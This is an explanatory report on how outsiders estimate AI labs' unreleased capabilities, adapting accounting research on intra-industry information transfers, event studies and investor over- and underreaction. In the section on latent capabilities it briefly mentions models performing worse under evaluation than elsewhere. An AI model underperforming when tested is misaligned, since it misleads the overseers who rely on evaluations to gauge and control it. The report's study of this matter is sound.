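# Inferring AI labs' undisclosed capabilities from rivals' disclosures and shared inputs

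## What outsiders try to infer, and from what

The labs that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have models they have not released. Outsiders need some idea of what these models can do, but the labs publish only part of what they know. Outsiders therefore turn to indirect evidence, such as what a lab's rivals announce, how much computing hardware it buys, and whom it hires. Investors have long assessed ordinary companies this way, and accounting researchers have studied the practice since the 1980s.

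When lab A announces a result, the basic question is how likely it is that lab B can already do the same.

In October 2026, anyone who saw one lab's announcement and guessed that a rival could match it would have been right. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. An internal Claude model had produced the core algorithm on October 16, eleven days before the paper appeared. An internal OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time. Correct guesses like this are easier to find than wrong ones, because matching results come to light when both labs announce them, while a lab that tried the same problem and failed has little reason to tell anyone.

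### Three different things to estimate

The narrowest thing outsiders try to infer is whether any model inside lab B can do a specific task. That question has a definite answer only if it specifies a date and a budget. Anthropic's model used 14 million output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) to find the 3-SAT algorithm. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, took about 130 billion tokens and millions of dollars in computing, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). That is roughly nine thousand times as many tokens. The problems differ and the two counts may not cover the same kind of work, so the ratio doesn't show which model is better. But a lab could easily have a model that can solve a problem and be unwilling to pay for the attempt.

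A broader target is the overall capability of B's best unreleased model, expressed as a score such as an average over many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). This is probably what a regulator most wants to know when deciding how closely to watch a lab.

Outsiders also try to infer how many months B is ahead of, or behind, what is public. If B's internal model performs in June at a level that the best public model reaches in October, B was four months ahead in June. Nobody can measure this lead at the time, because it depends on public models that do not exist yet. It can only be forecast or worked out afterward. Two delays affect it. The release lag is the time between a lab first having a capability and the public being able to use it or read about it. The rival lag is the time between one lab reaching a capability and a given rival reaching it.

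People conflate these targets, which are hard to convert into one another. Converting a score into months requires an assumption about the speed of progress. Inferring a specific capability from a score is even less reliable, because AI performance is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, calls it "jagged", meaning that a system can manage some very hard tasks and fail at easier ones. OpenAI ran its model on all six open Millennium Prize problems in mathematics and announced a proof for one. Someone who knew the model's exact benchmark scores could not have predicted from them which problem that would be.

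### Trained, in use, released

Bengio and colleagues divide the making of a general-purpose AI system into overlapping stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by alternating between training and testing until it meets their specifications. They combine the model with other software into a working system, which they deploy inside the company or to customers. They keep updating the system after release.

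A trained model may sit idle for a while. It enters internal use when staff start using it to write code, run experiments or generate training data, and it counts as released only when people outside the lab can use it. Writers disagree on what to call the stage between idleness and release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model by the sensitive work it does, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. Most earlier authors reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. The wider definition makes sense for someone worried about accidents inside a lab, but someone guessing at hidden capability needs to know whether the public has the model.

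Even releasing a model does not necessarily reveal all of a lab's capabilities. A lab can train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller ones trained on its outputs, a technique called distillation. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) includes an academic researcher's description of this practice. A lab may also have software around the model that its customers lack. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort ran as many as 10,000 copies at once as coordinating agents, and a customer with the same model and a chat window would not have had the same capability.

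The line between training a model and using it is also blurry in law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) criticises rules that exempt "research" and cover "deployment", because a working internal system can pass as research. The paper also describes how internal use affects later releases. A lab that speeds up its own research with its best models is shaping which public models will exist, and when. An estimate of a lab's current internal capabilities is therefore partly a forecast of what it will sell.

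Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. The researchers were more divided on whether labs would release models able to speed up AI research itself. Of the 20 who took a clear position, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. The reasons given for keeping models internal included not wanting to help competitors, which came up in 12 interviews, and the shortage of computing power, which came up in ten. Ten people also raised the main reason to release them, which is that labs need revenue and investors. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may well be the ones most interested in the subject, so the counts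 deserve only modest weight.

### Capabilities a lab does not know it has

Lab B often doesn't know what its own models can do, although we have assumed so far that it does. A latent capability is something a model can do that its developer has not yet tried or noticed. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect many of these: developers cannot always predict what will emerge from a training run, tests before release are unreliable, and in some experiments models performed worse under evaluation than in other settings.

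OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a well-documented example. By its own account, OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28, 2026. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try the new model on every one still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterwards. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that the agents reached their proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. A formal check by computer took another 17 hours. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its public system at the time.

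In hindsight, OpenAI could more or less solve the problem on September 1. The model existed, and four days of heavy computing were enough, although training continued throughout and the model may have been stronger by the end. But nobody at the company could have told a regulator this at the time, and an inspector with complete access that morning would have found excellent mathematics scores but no proof.

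The rumour also changed what an outsider would have wanted to estimate. Peer disclosure means anything one lab makes public that others use to judge a different lab, and here something weaker than a disclosure was enough to make a lab test itself. When competitors hear that a problem has been solved, they all learn that it is worth attempting. So whether lab B can already solve it and whether B will be able to by next week can have quite different answers, and the announcement itself affects the second.

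If the rumour came from its apparent source, it was inaccurate. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked for almost a year on closely related problems, using both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. In the statement that Willison summarises, Buckmaster dates their breakthrough to August 15 and reports that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster said he was making no accusation. The uncertainty is still a problem for an outsider counting successes, because a result reveals more about the state of the field if two labs reached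 it independently than if one had a hint from the other.

### What outsiders cannot see, and what they use instead

Bengio and colleagues discuss two obstacles separately: gaps in scientific understanding, which limit even the labs, and "information asymmetries" between labs and outsiders. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests. Policymakers and independent researchers mostly do not, and they know least about systems that labs use only internally. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Some of the secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

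Outsiders cannot learn what a lab's model can do by building a comparable one, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues cite cost growth of about 3.5 times a year, which would take the largest training runs past a billion dollars by 2027. Fuller disclosure would help with access but would do little to reveal latent capabilities, because the lab does not know about them either.

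Judgements based on public models can quickly go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematics problems that need novel insight. This was a reasonable summary of their evidence, which dated from before December 2025. Within seven months of publication, an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem.

Labs have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally, as Charnock and colleagues point out, though a few laws now require some reporting. They propose disclosures that match fairly closely what outsiders try to infer. A lab would report its internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks, which would help show their overall level, and any step change in a field such as hacking, which would help show specific capabilities. It would also say how its internal models relate to its public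 ones, and what share of the computing power it uses to run models, rather than train them, goes to the internal ones. Charnock and colleagues think this share would let outsiders predict capabilities more accurately, because a model can often do more when it runs with more computing power.

Without such reports, outsiders make do with substitutes:

- A rival's published result shows that a task is possible with something like the methods and machines of the day.
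- Silence may mean that a lab has nothing to show, or that it has something it would rather keep quiet.
- Purchases of chips and electricity limit how large a model a lab can train and how many copies it can run.
- Hiring and departures hint at what a lab is working on, and they carry know-how from one lab to another.

Several labs get their chips, power, data and staff from the same suppliers or market, so evidence about these shared inputs often applies to the leading labs as a group as much as to any one lab.

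Regulators already rely on inferences of this kind. Some rules use the computing power used to train a model to decide which requirements apply to it, which amounts to guessing capability from an input. Bengio and colleagues warn that the guess gets worse as developers gain more from computing power applied when a model is in use. Forecasters need estimates of unreleased models to date future milestones, and investors need them to value the labs and their suppliers. Labs also make inferences about one another, as OpenAI did in September. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a lab publicly reveals that it has moved computing power towards internal research, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own.

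### Information transfer

Accounting researchers use the term "information transfer" when news from one firm changes beliefs about another. The same news can raise or lower expectations for the other firm, depending on its cause. For example, if a department-store chain reports poor holiday sales, shares of a second chain that has announced nothing may fall because investors suspect that shoppers everywhere are spending less, or rise because they think the first chain is losing customers to the second.

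The AI case has the same structure. If OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis thanks to chips and training methods that Anthropic also has, the news should raise an outsider's estimate of Anthropic's capabilities, but the estimate should hardly change if the result depended on an idea that only OpenAI had. The comparison with shares is useful because stock markets supply many dated announcements, each with a price reaction, and the second firm usually reports its own figures later. Researchers can therefore check whether investors drew the right conclusion and see which mistakes they tend to make.

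AI labs give outsiders much less to check their inferences against than retailers do. Retailers report every quarter, on dates investors know in advance. A lab announces a result when it suits the lab, so an outsider cannot tell a late announcement from one that will never come. Labs also choose their own benchmarks and budgets, while retailers count sales in money under common accounting rules. No agreed unit covers both a 3-SAT algorithm and a proof about fluids.

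The retailer also publishes figures that settle the matter within weeks or months, whereas a lab may never publish the fact that would settle it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. Outsiders therefore know that both labs found weaknesses, but not which lab was first, by how long, or whether they found the same ones.

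## How accounting research measures what one firm's news says about another

When one department-store chain reports strong sales and a second chain's shares rise the same day, the report may not be the cause. The whole stock market may have risen, or investors may have expected the strong sales for weeks. Accounting researchers address both problems with an event study, which compares how a share's price moved around the time of the news with how it would probably have moved anyway.

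### The event study, step by step

Researchers start by choosing a firm that makes an announcement and peers that do not. Most studies take the peers from an industry classification, such as the four-digit codes of the US Standard Industrial Classification. These codes miss some obvious pairs. In *Positive and Negative Information Transfers from Management Forecasts*, Kim, Lacina and Park (2008) mention that a business directory listed IBM among Intel's top rivals, although the two had different codes. *Intra-Life Cycle Information Transfers* instead groups companies by stage of development, reasoning that young companies such as Uber and Airbnb have similar problems in different markets. Peers at the same stage reacted to one another's earnings even across industries, and industry peers reacted less when they were at different stages.

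The next step is to work out how each peer's shares normally move with the market. The usual tool is the market model:

$$R_{it} = a_i + b_i R_{mt} + e_{it}$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on peer $i$'s shares on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the market return. The coefficient $b_i$ measures how strongly the peer follows the market, $a_i$ is the peer's average return when the market return is zero, and $e_{it}$ is the part of the peer's return that the market does not explain. Kim and colleagues fitted this line to 200 trading days, ending 21 days before the announcement. Stopping early keeps leaks and rumours about the news from affecting the estimate of normal returns.

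The researcher then puts the market's actual return on the announcement day into the fitted line and subtracts the prediction from what the peer's shares really did. The difference is the abnormal return:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat{a}_i + \hat{b}_i R_{mt})$$

Many studies add up abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaks early or investors react late. Kim and colleagues used four days, from two days before the announcement to one day after it. A longer window also picks up more unrelated news. *Warp speed price moves* (2026) measures returns over a single minute. The one-minute returns of companies that had announced nothing were slightly more spread out than usual when a firm in another industry reported, and much more spread out when the firm was in their own industry. Coincidence is a poor explanation because so little else happens in a minute.

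Investors have already allowed for what they expected, so the researcher also needs the surprise, which is the difference between what the firm announced and what people expected. Kim and colleagues used the latest published analyst forecast as the expectation and expressed the surprise as a fraction of it. If analysts expected earnings of \$1.00 a share and the company announced \$1.10, the surprise was 0.10, or 10%.

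Finally, the researcher collects many announcements and regresses the peers' abnormal returns on the announcers' surprises:

$$AR_i = \alpha + \beta S_j + u_i$$

Here $S_j$ is the surprise in announcer $j$'s news, $u_i$ is noise, and $\alpha$ is the average abnormal return of peers when there is no surprise. The slope $\beta$ is the information transfer, meaning the average change in a peer's abnormal return for each unit of surprise. Good news for the announcer tends to be good news for its peers if the slope is positive and bad news for them if it is negative. A slope near zero is ambiguous, because the peers may not have reacted or some may have gained while others lost.

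In this example with invented numbers, chain A makes four announcements, and the researcher wants to know what they reveal about chain B. For simplicity, B's market model stays the same throughout, with $a$ = 0.02% and $b$ = 1.2.

| A's announcement | A's surprise | Market return | Predicted return for B | Actual return for B | B's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10% | −0.10% | −0.10% | −0.35% | −0.25% |
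| 2 | −5% | +0.40% | +0.50% | +0.40% | −0.10% |
| 3 | +5% | −0.60% | −0.70% | −0.65% | +0.05% |
| 4 | +10% | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.92% | +0.30% |

B's shares rose after the second announcement, but by less than the market model predicts, so the abnormal return is negative. After the third they fell by less than predicted, so that abnormal return is positive. The best-fitting line through the four points has $\alpha$ = 0 and $\beta$ = 0.025. If A next beats expectations by 8%, the best guess is that B's shares will do 0.2% better than the market model predicts. A real study would need far more than four points and would have many peers.

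### How much of the news carries over

Firth found in 1976 that the shares of similar companies move together when one of them reports earnings, but later researchers mostly start from Foster (1981). EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide to the method, calls it the founding study of the field. Foster found that when a company released earnings, the share prices of other firms in its industry tended to move in the same direction as its own. The reaction was stronger among firms that earned a larger share of their revenue in the reporting company's line of business.

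The comparison by revenue makes a market-wide coincidence unlikely, but an industry-wide one is harder to rule out. If fuel prices drop on the morning an airline reports, every airline's shares may rise, and those that fly the most will probably rise the most, even if investors ignore the report. *Intra-industry information releases* (1987) used the half-yearly earnings of Australian firms to examine this "omitted factor" explanation of Foster's results.

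Han, Wild and Ramesh tried to solve the problem in 1989 by adding a second index to the market model, so that it also predicts a peer's return from the return of its industry. Kim and colleagues report that the transfer from managers' earnings forecasts then became very weak at best. But an announcement that lifts every firm in the industry also lifts the industry index, so controlling for the index removes the effect the researcher is looking for. The true transfer is probably smaller than the one-index model estimates but larger than the two-index model estimates.

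The effects are small whether peers are grouped by stage of development or by industry. *Intra-Life Cycle Information Transfers* sorted announcers into ten groups by the size of their earnings surprise. The average three-day return of peers at the same stage of development differed by only 0.08 to 0.16 percentage points between the groups with the worst and best surprises, about as much as earlier studies had found within industries. In the sample that Kim and colleagues assembled, the median abnormal return of the announcing firms was +2.88% when the news was good and −5.84% when it was bad, a gap of almost nine percentage points. For other firms in the same industry, the medians were −0.13% and −0.32%, a gap of about a fifth of a point.

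Kim and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Pownall and Waymire, which found that firms' share prices react less to reports from others in their industry if the firms publish their own earnings forecasts. Investors already know more about these firms. This is mildly encouraging for anyone studying a secretive AI lab, because rivals' news should be more informative about a lab that has said little itself.

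### Using early announcers to predict late ones

Researchers can also check investors' conclusions about a peer against the figures the peer later publishes. Freeman and Tse (1992) do this by predicting earnings in *An earnings prediction approach to examining intercompany information transfers*. Ramnath (2002), in *Investor and Analyst Reactions to Earnings Announcements of Related Firms*, makes use of the fact that companies in an industry do not all report on the same day.

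Ramnath looked at the analysts' forecast error for the first firm in an industry to report, and asked whether it helped to predict their errors for the firms that reported later. In its simplest form the test is another regression:

$$F_i = c + d\,F_1 + v_i$$

$F_1$ is the error for the first announcer, $F_i$ is the error for a later one, and $v_i$ is noise. If analysts' errors about each company were unrelated, $d$ would be zero. Ramnath found that the first error helped predict the later ones. For example, analysts who underestimate consumer spending will tend to underestimate every shop's earnings, and the first shop's report will reveal the mistake.

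The test also shows that investors and analysts did not use all the available information. They revised their expectations for the later firms too little, so those firms' returns were partly predictable in the days after the first announcement.

Ramnath's design is closer than the price studies to what outsiders want to do with AI labs, because it lets researchers check the inference against facts about the second firm. It also suggests that someone who finds they badly underestimated one lab's unreleased model should ask whether they made the same mistake about the other labs.

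### Why good news for one firm can be bad for another

As the example of poor holiday sales showed, one firm's news can move a peer's value in either direction. The two firms may gain or lose together, which is the shared-fortune effect (often called "contagion" in the finance literature), or one may gain at the other's expense, which is the competitive effect. An event study measures only the net of the two effects.

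Bankruptcies make a good test because the news is clearly bad for the firm. Ray (1998), in *Essay I. Intra-Industry Contagion and Competitive Effects Associated With Corporate Liquidation Announcements*, describes Chrysler's application for an instalment of its government loan guarantee around 1981. Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, said that its share of new car sales fell by nearly two percentage points because buyers feared it would go bankrupt. Those who still needed a car could go to Ford, but they might also have concluded that the whole American car industry was in trouble.

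*Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) is the standard study of this question and covers filings from 1970 to 1989. On average, a bankruptcy announcement cut the value of a portfolio of the firm's competitors by 1%, so the harm from shared conditions outweighed the benefit of a weakened competitor. The loss was larger in industries with a lot of debt, and where the bankrupt firm's shares had usually moved with those of its competitors. Debt magnifies the effect on shareholders of any change in a business's value. If lenders financed half of the business, a 1% fall in its value costs shareholders about 2%.

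In industries with few firms and little debt, competitors gained, by about 2.2% according to EventStudyTools. Lang and Stulz measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of every firm's share of sales. The index is 0.25 for four equal firms and 0.01 for a hundred. Ray explains that a few large survivors can keep the extra profit from a failed firm's customers, whereas in a perfectly competitive industry new supply quickly eliminates that profit, so the survivors' shareholders cannot gain much.

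Even a bankruptcy can be hard to interpret. Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, a firm keeps operating while it tries to reorganise, and only six of the firms that Lang and Stulz studied later went into liquidation. Investors in a competitor therefore had to guess whether the bankrupt firm would close or return with less debt. Ray studied outright liquidations for this reason.

Kim and colleagues asked whether the two effects can hide each other. In the invented example above, suppose a third chain, C, competes directly with A and its abnormal returns are the exact opposite of B's, so its slope is −0.025. A researcher who puts B and C into one regression gets a slope of zero and may conclude that A's news contains no information for investors, although it moved both share prices every time.

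To look for this, they collected 256 forecasts that company managers made of their own firms' earnings between 1987 and 1993. They counted a company as a rival if a Hoover's business directory or the forecaster's annual report named it as one, and as a non-rival if it merely had the same industry code. They then let the slope differ between the two groups:

$$AR_i = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 D_i + \alpha_2 S_j + \alpha_3 S_j D_i + u_i$$

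$D_i$ equals 1 for a rival and 0 for a non-rival, so the slope is $\alpha_2$ for non-rivals and $\alpha_2 + \alpha_3$ for rivals. With controls for the market and the industry, the slope was 0.0030 for non-rivals and −0.0080 for rivals. If a manager's forecast was 10% above what analysts expected, non-rivals' shares did about 0.03% better than predicted over the four days, and rivals' shares did about 0.08% worse. Both slopes were narrowly statistically significant.

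When Kim and colleagues treated all 5,041 observations alike, the slope was 0.0023 and no longer significant. They argue that the positive and negative effects had offset each other. That can explain only part of the result, because rivals made up a tenth of the observations and lowered the slope by about a quarter. The estimate also became much less precise. The negative slope for rivals depends on the industry control, so it shows that rivals did worse than their industry, which is a weaker finding than a fall in their share prices. Without the control, the slope for rivals was −0.0025 and could easily have been due to chance.

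The evidence from revenue is more convincing. In 104 of the cases, managers forecast revenue as well as earnings, and Kim and colleagues put both surprises into the same regression. For rivals in the same industry, with only the market control, the slope on revenue was −0.081 overall and −0.207 in announcements that investors took as bad news. In those bad-news announcements, a revenue forecast 10% below expectations went with a gain of about 2% for rivals, while the slope on earnings was slightly positive. Lost sales tend to go to another firm, whereas lower earnings often reflect costs that all firms face. The revenue result also held when they included rivals from other industries, but the negative slope on earnings disappeared.

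In one of the announcements, from July 1993, Dell issued a bleak forecast, and its chairman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company did not expect to have a competitive notebook computer until the end of the year. The remark about notebooks pointed to a problem at Dell, which was good news for other makers, whereas the forecast alone might have raised worries about demand for computers. When articles included such details, the negative transfer to rivals was stronger.

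The lists of rivals date from 1994 to 1998, after the forecasts, so some pairs may not have been competitors at the time. The thousands of observations come from only 256 forecasts, and firms in one industry tend to move together, so the sample provides less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. The transfers explain less than 2% of the variation in peers' abnormal returns, as Kim and colleagues stress, so even a real average effect can be nearly useless for judging one company on one day.

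Drug approvals are perhaps this literature's closest parallel to an AI lab's technical result. According to EventStudyTools, news that the US regulator has approved a drug can hurt the maker of a directly competing drug and help companies developing others of the same class, because the approval makes theirs look more likely to succeed. A published AI result similarly shows rivals that something can be done.

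But share prices measure what a company is worth, while outsiders judging a lab want to know what it can do. A breakthrough at one lab could take customers from another and reduce its value without making its models worse. Most of the competitive effect should therefore disappear when the question is about capability. Some of it remains if the first lab succeeded by hiring the second lab's researchers or buying chips that the second lab needed. Applying the negative slopes for rivals directly to AI capabilities would give the wrong sign in most cases.

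### Valuing a firm that publishes nothing

The event studies measure reactions without explaining how one firm's results should enter an estimate of another. Hart and Jorgensen (2021), in *Accounting-based Valuation with Inter-firm Information Transfers*, supply a theory for this. They work with abnormal earnings, which are a firm's earnings beyond a normal return on the money invested in it. For two firms A and B, the simplest version is:

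$$x_B(t+1) = \omega_{BB}\,x_B(t) + \omega_{BA}\,x_A(t) + \varepsilon_B(t+1)$$

B's abnormal earnings next period, $x_B(t+1)$, depend on its own current earnings, A's current earnings, and an unpredictable term $\varepsilon_B$. The coefficient on A's earnings, $\omega_{BA}$, is positive if A's success tends to precede B's and negative if A's success comes at B's expense.

Hart and Jorgensen extend the model to a firm that publishes one set of accounts and then stops. As an invented example, let $\omega_{BB}$ be 0.5 and $\omega_{BA}$ be 0.1. B last reported abnormal earnings of \$20 million when A reported \$100 million, so the forecast for B's next period is 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = \$20 million. If B publishes nothing that period and A reports \$150 million, the \$20 million forecast takes the place of B's missing figure, and the forecast for the following period is 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 150 = \$25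 million. An outsider can keep updating the forecast this way for as long as A reports, even if B never does again.

However, the outsider never sees $\varepsilon_B$, and part of each period's error carries over into the next. The typical error settles at about 1.15 times that of a single period when $\omega_{BB}$ is 0.5, because old errors fade quickly, and at about 2.3 times when $\omega_{BB}$ is 0.9. News from a peer is therefore a poorer substitute for a firm's own accounts when the firm's private gains and losses last a long time.

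The calculation also assumes that everyone knows the two coefficients. In practice an analyst would have to estimate them from years in which both firms reported, which is impossible if one firm has never reported.

### When the news changes uncertainty

The studies so far all test whether news about one firm moves the expected value of another. But news can also be informative by reducing uncertainty while leaving the expected value unchanged. Suppose investors expect a peer to earn \$10 million, give or take \$4 million. After the announcing firm reports, they still expect \$10 million, but give or take \$2 million. The peer's share price may hardly move, and a regression on abnormal returns would show no transfer.

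In *Intra-industry information transfers*, Hann, Kim and Zheng (2019) looked for this kind of change in option prices. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date, and it is worth more when the share price might move a lot. Researchers can therefore use an option's price to calculate how much movement investors expect, which is called implied volatility. Hann and colleagues used it to measure uncertainty about a firm.

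According to a summary by HKUST, a co-author's university in Hong Kong, Hann and colleagues used 24,232 quarterly observations of 3,030 firms in 217 industries from 1997 to 2017. For each industry and quarter, they matched the first firm to report with peers that reported at least ten trading days later, because a peer's own report would also change the uncertainty about that peer. Around the first announcement, the implied volatilities of the announcer and its peers tended to change in the same direction. This link remained after they allowed for the ordinary transfer of information through share returns.

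The effect was stronger when the announcer's accounts were of higher quality, when its earnings news was positive, and when the wider economy was more uncertain. It was also stronger for long-dated options because, according to HKUST's summary, short-dated options mostly reflect short-lived matters at one company, while uncertainty about an industry lasts longer. Implied volatility also includes what investors will pay for protection against large moves, so it is not a pure measure of uncertainty. Hann and colleagues found that this premium for the first announcer was linked to the premium for its peers, so part of what carries over may be the premium rather than uncertainty.

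Large industry leaders had more effect on their peers than other announcers. In *A Guide for Turbulent Times* (2019), an article from her business school, Maryland Smith, Hann gives the example of Walmart after Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods. Investors did not know how badly Amazon would hurt established retailers, and Walmart's next earnings report could help settle that for the whole industry, whether the answer was good or bad.

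## Documented errors in reading one firm from another

Ramnath found that investors and analysts learned too little from the first report in an industry. Others have found the opposite mistake, and further ways one firm's news can mislead people about another.

### Reading too much into a peer's report

Thomas and Zhang (2008), in *Overreaction to Intra-industry Information Transfers?*, found that when a company's share price moved in response to earnings reports from other firms in its industry, it tended to move in the opposite direction when the company reported its own earnings later in the season. The first move would not have helped predict the second if investors had judged the early reports correctly. For example, if a retailer's shares rise 3% when a rival reports strong sales, but the retailer's own figures justify a rise of only 2%, its shares will lose about 1% when it reports.

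LeCompte's *Bet Against Big Sympathy Moves?* summarises a 2006 draft of the study, which used 245,742 quarterly observations of companies from 1973 to 2005. The draft tested buying the tenth of companies whose shares had done worst on their peers' news and betting against the tenth that had done best, holding both positions from the day before each company's own report to the day after. This earned about 1% a quarter on average. That figure compares the two extremes, so the reversal for a typical company was much smaller.

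Overreaction and Ramnath's underreaction can both occur at once, as a regression with two terms shows:

$$R_B^{\text{own}} = \alpha + \beta_1 R_B^{\text{peer}} + \beta_2 R_A + u$$

Here $R_B^{\text{own}}$ is company B's return when it reports its own earnings, $R_B^{\text{peer}}$ and $R_A$ are B's and A's returns on the earlier day when A reported, and $u$ is noise. *Private Information Production and the Efficiency of Intra-Industry Information Transfers* (2025) estimated this for US companies from 2003 to 2021, with some control variables, and found that $\beta_1$ was negative and $\beta_2$ positive. Among companies whose peers had equally good news, those whose shares rose more on that news tended to have lower returns when they reported their own earnings. Among companies whose shares rose equally, those whose peers had better news tended to have higher returns when they reported. Investors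 seem to have given too little weight to A's report, and too much to their own ideas about what it meant for B.

The same study found that a peer's report prompts people to look for their own information. After the first company in an industry reported, the share of information that analysts had in common about a company that reported later fell by 18%, and the estimated precision of their private information rose by 25%. Both errors were larger where these changes were larger. This fits an older finding in psychology that people overrate what they work out for themselves. Thomas and Zhang instead proposed that investors infer too much about the current quarter from an early report, and too little about later quarters.

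The overreaction may have faded since. Chung, Hrazdil and Trottier (2014), in *Industry classification and the efficiency of intra-industry information transfers*, tested whether it depended on how researchers group companies. They reproduced the original result with the standard US industry codes, then switched to a newer system, the Global Industry Classification Standard, and added more recent data. The overreaction disappeared in the recent years, so the period seems to matter more than the classification. Chung, Hrazdil and Trottier (2015), in *On the efficiency of intra-industry information transfers*, linked the decline to busier markets, in which traders could more easily profit from correcting such mistakes.

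*Private Information Production* still found overreaction under both classifications, which conflicts with Chung and colleagues' account. But it pools 19 years of data, and a strong effect in the early years could account for the average. Even if they are right, their explanation offers little reassurance to anyone judging AI labs, because it is much harder to make money by correcting an overestimate of an unreleased model.

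Markets with many amateur investors may be more prone to the error. *The leaders' shadow* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,592 observations from the Chinese stock market between 2010 and 2019. Smaller companies' shares moved with news from the three largest companies in their industry, then partly reversed when the smaller companies reported. Trading by individuals, but not by institutions, contributed to the overreaction. The companies whose shares had risen most on the leaders' news also tended to report earnings below analysts' forecasts, which suggests investors had misjudged the businesses themselves.

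The size of the effect in China is uncertain because some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. A quarter of the smaller companies' reactions were below −3.4%, yet the paper gives the average for the lowest fifth as −0.14%.

Investors may also treat two companies as similar because they share an industry label. Krueger, Landier and Thesmar give the example of Schweitzer-Mauduit, a maker of cigarette paper that is officially classified in the paper industry but whose sales depend on smokers. They predict that investors who think in categories will overreact to paper-industry news when valuing such a company, and that its share price will later return towards its true value.

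Joint news coverage can have a similar effect. Xia and Zhang (2023), in *Media Co-Coverage and Overreaction in Cross-Industry Information Transfers*, studied companies from different industries that the financial media had started to cover together. One company's shares began reacting to the other's earnings only after the joint coverage started, and these reactions later reversed. Journalists and forecasters routinely mention the leading AI labs together, and this alone could make people think the labs' capabilities are closer than they are.

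### Treating weak and strong evidence alike

One company's earnings may predict another's very well or very poorly. In *Overreaction or Underreaction to Intra-Industry Earnings Information Transfer*, Cheng, Fang and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that investors allow too little for this difference, an idea they call the moderated confidence hypothesis. As an invented example, suppose that when one company beats expectations by 10%, its peer typically later beats them by 8% in one industry and by 2% in another. An investor who guesses 5% in both cases underreacts in the first industry, where the evidence is good, and overreacts in the second, where it is poor.

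Cheng and colleagues found overreaction on average in a large sample of companies from many countries. Underreaction was more likely in countries where investors have plenty of information about companies, which should make peers' earnings a more precise guide. Overreaction was more likely in countries with individualistic cultures and less likely in those where people strongly dislike uncertainty. These comparisons are only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because countries differ in many other ways.

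LeCompte's summary of Thomas and Zhang offers more direct support, reporting that overreaction seemed to be greater in industries where companies' earnings were only weakly correlated. *Private Information Production and the Efficiency of Intra-Industry Information Transfers* found stronger overreaction when the reporting company sold very similar products, which is harder to fit with the hypothesis because such a company should be an especially good guide. Its explanation is that close peers are often also rivals, which makes their news ambiguous. The paper also found more overreaction on days when some peers had good news and others had bad, as the hypothesis predicts, but the statistical support for this was weak.

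Checking how well a type of evidence has predicted in the past helps an outsider decide how much to change an estimate. A vivid announcement may deserve the same weight as a dull one.

### Leaning on peers when a firm is silent

Companies in some countries report earnings only twice a year, so their investors get no new figures in alternate quarters. Arif and De George (2020), in *The Dark Side of Low Financial Reporting Frequency*, studied how these companies' shares reacted when large US companies in the same industry reported. The shares were almost twice as sensitive to the American news in quarters without a report of their own as in the others. They partly reversed when the companies next reported, so investors had relied on peers too much, even allowing for how little else they had to go on.

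An earlier draft, *Does financial reporting frequency affect how earnings news travels around the world?* (Arif and De George, 2015), matched 2,731 announcements by US companies from 2001 to 2012 to 20,766 stocks in 31 other countries. To avoid counting reactions to local news, it excluded cases where another company in the foreign stock's country and industry reported at about the same time as the US company.

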